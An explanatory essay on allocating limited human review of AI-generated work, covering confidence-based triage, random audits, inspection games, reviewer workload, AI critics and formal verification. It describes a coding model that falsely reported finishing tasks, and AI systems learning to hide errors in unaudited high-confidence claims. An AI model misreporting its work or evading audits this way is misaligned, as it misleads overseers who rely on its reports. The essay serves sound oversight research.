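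Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how far this holds for safety research. Saving effort requires a stronger condition. In the matrix example, the small checks had to be much easier than the large one to make up for the extra chances of a mistake and the reduced effort available for each. The comparison must also include the work of finding how the parts depend on one another. A reviewer can't do that one claim at a time, but listing the data behind all 40 claims might take only a few minutes, and would show that ten of them rely on the same data and so could all be wrong for the same reason.

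## How should a limited amount of human checking be spent?

A reviewer who finds that ten of the 40 claims use the same data can check that data once, but still has to decide how to divide the remaining time among the other claims. Suppose the organisation allows one hour per report and two of the 40 claims are wrong. As in the earlier foraging example, each source takes one minute to reach, and *t* minutes of reading catch a share 1 − e^(−t/2) of the errors.

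The reviewer could look briefly at every claim, audit a random sample, or concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong. For the last option, suppose the AI system labels 12 claims as low-confidence and these contain an average of 1.5 of the two errors.

| How the reviewer spends the hour | Reading time per claim | Chance of catching an error in a claim checked | Errors caught, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
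| All 40 claims | 0.5 minutes | 22% | 0.44 |
| 22 random claims | 1.7 minutes | 58% | 0.64 |
| 12 random claims | 4 minutes | 86% | 0.52 |
| The 12 low-confidence claims | 4 minutes | 86% | 1.30 |
| 9 low-confidence claims and 3 random others | 4 minutes | 86% | 1.02 |

Checking everything lightly does worst because opening 40 sources takes 40 of the 60 minutes, which leaves half a minute to read for each claim. If every citation opened instantly at the right passage, the reviewer could read for 1.5 minutes per claim and catch 1.06 errors, more than with any random sample. The formula also overstates how many errors light checks catch, because it assumes that the first half-minute of reading is the most productive. Few people could tell in half a minute whether hospital admissions were already falling before the programme began.

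With 12 claims and four minutes of reading for each, using the AI system's confidence to choose what to check catches two and a half times as many errors as choosing at random. That advantage depends entirely on how well the system's confidence predicts errors.

### Whether stated confidence is a useful guide

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much human review AI tools need for the kind of document work that regulated financial firms do. The six tasks included extracting terms from fund documents, screening names against a list and reconciling account balances. Ahuja ran four language models on each task in three set-ups:

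- The plain tool simply did the task.
- The second set-up also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each answer, and to decline if the document did not support one.
- The third did all this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

The study covered 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, with 5,093 scored answers. For four of the tasks, a script set the correct values first and then generated documents from them, so that the answer key would be exact. The other two tasks used real filings.

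Ahuja then calculated how many answers a person would have to review if they started with the least confident ones. Ahuja used half of the cases to find a confidence threshold at which the person could stop reviewing and leave no more than 1% of answers wrong. Ahuja then applied that threshold to the other half to see how much review it required and whether the remaining errors stayed within the limit.

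| | Plain tool | With sources and confidence | With self-checking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Answers a person must review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Combinations within the 1% error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average response time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

The plain tool needs full review because it doesn't state its confidence, so there is nothing to base a threshold on. This is partly a matter of definition, since a reviewer may know from experience which answers are risky. The tools extracted fixed fields correctly every time but got only 80% of reconciliation answers right, so a reviewer who knew this could focus on the reconciliations even without stated confidence.

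Ahuja describes self-checking as the only set-up that exceeded the error limit, but the set-up without it also did so in three of 20 combinations, so the two differ by only one combination. The case for self-checking is also weak, because it nearly doubled the response time and reduced review by only five percentage points. Ahuja calculated in hindsight that self-checking needed at least 47% review to stay within the limit, so reviewing 44% was probably too little.

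The study used no human reviewers. Its calculation counts every error in a reviewed answer as caught, which is why the plain tool never exceeded the limit. Real reviewers would miss some errors, and Ahuja expects real documents to be messier than the generated ones.

The confidence signals were also weak. Given one right and one wrong answer, the tools in the second set-up would be more confident in the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%. If the labels on the 40-claim report distinguished right claims from wrong ones at the 63% rate, the 12 low-confidence claims would contain about 1.1 errors, and the reviewer would catch 0.94 errors instead of 1.30. At 52%, the reviewer would catch 0.58 errors, fewer than by checking 22 claims at random.

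### Why some checks should be random

A reviewer who checks only low-confidence claims never learns how many of the others are wrong. Using three of the 12 checks per report on random high-confidence claims reduces the errors caught per report from 1.30 to 1.02, but it lets the reviewer estimate how often those claims are wrong. With five reports a day, the reviewer would make 300 random checks in 20 working days. If the reviewer found no errors in them, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.1% of the high-confidence claims were wrong.

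Random checks matter more if the AI system can learn what triggers a check. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training on the reviewer's verdicts favours errors that escape checks. Suppose such training eventually moves both errors into the high-confidence claims. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence claims would then catch nothing, and might conclude that the AI has become very accurate. A reviewer who also makes the random checks would find about 19 errors among high-confidence claims in those 20 days, instead of about five, and would know that the confidence labels were no longer reliable.

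Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to spend effort on inspecting. Let *G* be what the AI system gains from an error that gets through, *P* what it loses if the reviewer catches the error, *a* the chance that the reviewer audits the claim, and *d* the chance that an audit finds the error. The error does not pay if

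a × d × P ≥ (1 − a × d) × G,

which rearranges to

a ≥ G / [d × (G + P)].

If the reviewer never audits a certain kind of claim, *a* is zero and no penalty can discourage errors there. Checking three of 28 high-confidence claims at random makes *a* about 11%. With *d* at 86%, the penalty for getting caught would have to be about ten times what the AI gains from an undetected error. These gains and losses would be differences in training reward, so audits only measure errors, and can't discourage them, unless developers train on the results.

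Under the check-or-accept rule, if each missed error loses an hour, a five-minute audit is worth the reviewer's time only if nearly 10% of the claims are wrong. If audits make errors rare, a reviewer who decides case by case will stop auditing, and making errors will become advantageous again. The organisation therefore has to fix the audit rate in advance and keep to it even when the audits find nothing. This conclusion is inferred from standard game theory, and none of the experiments on people checking AI has tested it.

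### When output grows faster than accuracy

The reviewer can spend an hour on each report only while there are few enough reports. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the time each one requires and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect that, as AI output grows, sampling and triage will replace exhaustive review.

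More accurate AI does not necessarily reduce total harm. In Naito's example, AI-assisted development triples the applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. An agency that used to approve 40 harmful applications out of 1,000 now approves 60 out of 3,000.

It would rise further if reviewers had less time for each item. Suppose three reports now arrive in the hour once spent on one, and each contains one error instead of two. The reports have 36 low-confidence claims between them, which contain three-quarters of the errors. The reviewer does best by checking 22 of these claims, which catches 0.8 of the three errors and lets 2.2 through, compared with 0.7 when there was one report an hour. The organisation therefore accepts three times as many errors an hour, even though the AI makes half as many per report. Naito cites a study that similarly found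 that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

Three times as many applications may also bring three times as many useful products, so total harm is not always the right measure. Naito replies that where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of serious failures determines what society can tolerate. This argument is persuasive for unsafe medicines, but much less so for reports where an error wastes an hour.

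Each added reviewer helps less than the last if the workload grows by a constant percentage. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and receives five reports a day that take an hour each. If the number of reports grows by 30% a year, the reviewer's day will be full in 1.8 years. A second reviewer postpones the overload by 2.6 years, a third by 1.5 and a fourth by 1.1. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much enters review by capping both submissions per person and total review time. Reviewers could then examine each item properly, but the queue would grow if submissions kept growing. The argument applies mainly to institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and journals, because a company that commissions its own AI reports can order fewer. Naito also describes the capacity limit as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated with data.

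Regulation has the same gap. According to Naito's summary, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to monitor them and detect and address anomalies. Naito objects that such rules specify what reviewers must do, but not how they are to keep up with the volume. Article 14 is therefore mainly about whether overseers are able to check, and an organisation could appoint a capable person and then give them far more than they have time to examine. Naito's proposal comes closer to a standard for effort. Institutions would use their records to find the workload at which reviewers begin to make more mistakes, keep the workload below it, and occasionally insert known errors to see whether reviewers have become worse at detecting them.

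### Handing checks to tests and AI critics

Naito excludes fields where software can verify whether work is correct, because human capacity need not limit them. Jarmak recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, such as a short script to test links.

Independent tests are especially useful because an AI system's report that it has finished is unreliable. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a coding model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of cases. Tests can still miss logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program may refund the wrong customer without producing an error.

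AI critics can look for errors that no test anticipates. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. People, mostly at independent security firms, have carefully assessed 1,752 of these and found 90.6% valid. A critic this accurate is a good guide to where people should look, although the figure doesn't show how many flaws it missed.

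AI has made software vulnerabilities much easier to find, which leaves people with more of them to judge and repair. According to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026), the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, prioritising and patching them.

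### What formal proofs leave for people to check

A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof can cover every input within stated limits, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. A proof-checking program verifies each step of the proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the software verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that at 239 entry points, the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB. The guarantee applies to a mathematical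 model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automated process produced the formal specifications from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and writing them uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

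Software checks the 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them. People have to decide whether the specification covers what they care about: whether these 239 entry points are the important ones, whether larger inputs matter, and whether the modelled machine behaves like a real one. A library could satisfy these specifications and still return a wrong answer, as long as it didn't crash.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. The theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. To find out what the computer has proved, a mathematician can concentrate on the formal version of that sentence and the definitions it uses.

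People can sometimes review one specification for a whole class of tasks. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from one proof language to another and proved the translations equivalent to the originals. Since "equivalent" means the same thing for every statement, a program could generate all the specifications, but few tasks have such a clear definition of success. The models completed 97% of the translations unaided, and people spent about two working days solving six difficult ones. Theorem estimates that doing all the work by hand would have taken 2.75 years.

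A poor specification can make a proof nearly worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns zero passes.

They also examined a system in which a language model writes programs together with their proofs. The proof checker accepted 99.1% of the system's output on one set of problems, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a guarantee tied to a separately defined specification. Almost 95% stated no condition that the result had to meet. Many of these programs may still have been correct, but the checker's acceptance was little evidence that they were. In a second system, which required every guarantee to refer to a specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs still failed hidden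 tests. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, agree that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing assumptions become the bottleneck.

There is no comparable specification for checking whether the programme in the reviewer's report caused the fall in admissions, so a person or an AI critic has to judge that.

### When the checker shares the worker's mistakes

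Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. If the system that does the work and the system that checks it have the same blind spots, the checker will approve the errors the worker is most likely to make. They make this argument with a theoretical model and do not measure how often the problem occurs.

A reviewer using the check-or-accept rule can underestimate how many errors remain when an AI system and its critic make the same mistakes. Suppose the system gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong and the critic catches 80% of errors, leaving ten. If the critic shares half of the system's mistakes, it misses all 25 of those and catches 80% of the other 25, so 30 errors remain. A reviewer who doesn't know about the shared mistakes still believes that only ten remain.

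| | Errors left by the critic, per 1,000 claims | Claims the reviewer checks | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 50 | 55% | 28 |
| Critic with independent errors | 10 | 15% | 8.8 |
| Critic that shares half the errors | 30 | 15% | 26 |

Here, as in earlier examples, checks take three minutes on average and find 80% of errors. The critic with shared errors saves the reviewer a lot of time but barely reduces the number of errors the organisation accepts.

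In Ahuja's study, one answer in the key wrongly put a client in a category it was too small for. Two models that gave the right answer lost marks, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing that a result looked implausible.

A proof checker is much less exposed to this problem, because it applies fixed rules and does not learn from the same data as the model that wrote the proof. But if one AI system writes both the program and the specification, it can build the same misunderstanding into each, and the checker will still accept the proof.

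If the random audits include claims that the critic has passed, the reviewer can test whether the critic shares the AI's errors. In 300 four-minute checks of such claims, the reviewer would find two or three errors on average if the critic's errors were independent of the AI's, and about eight if the critic shared half of the AI's mistakes.
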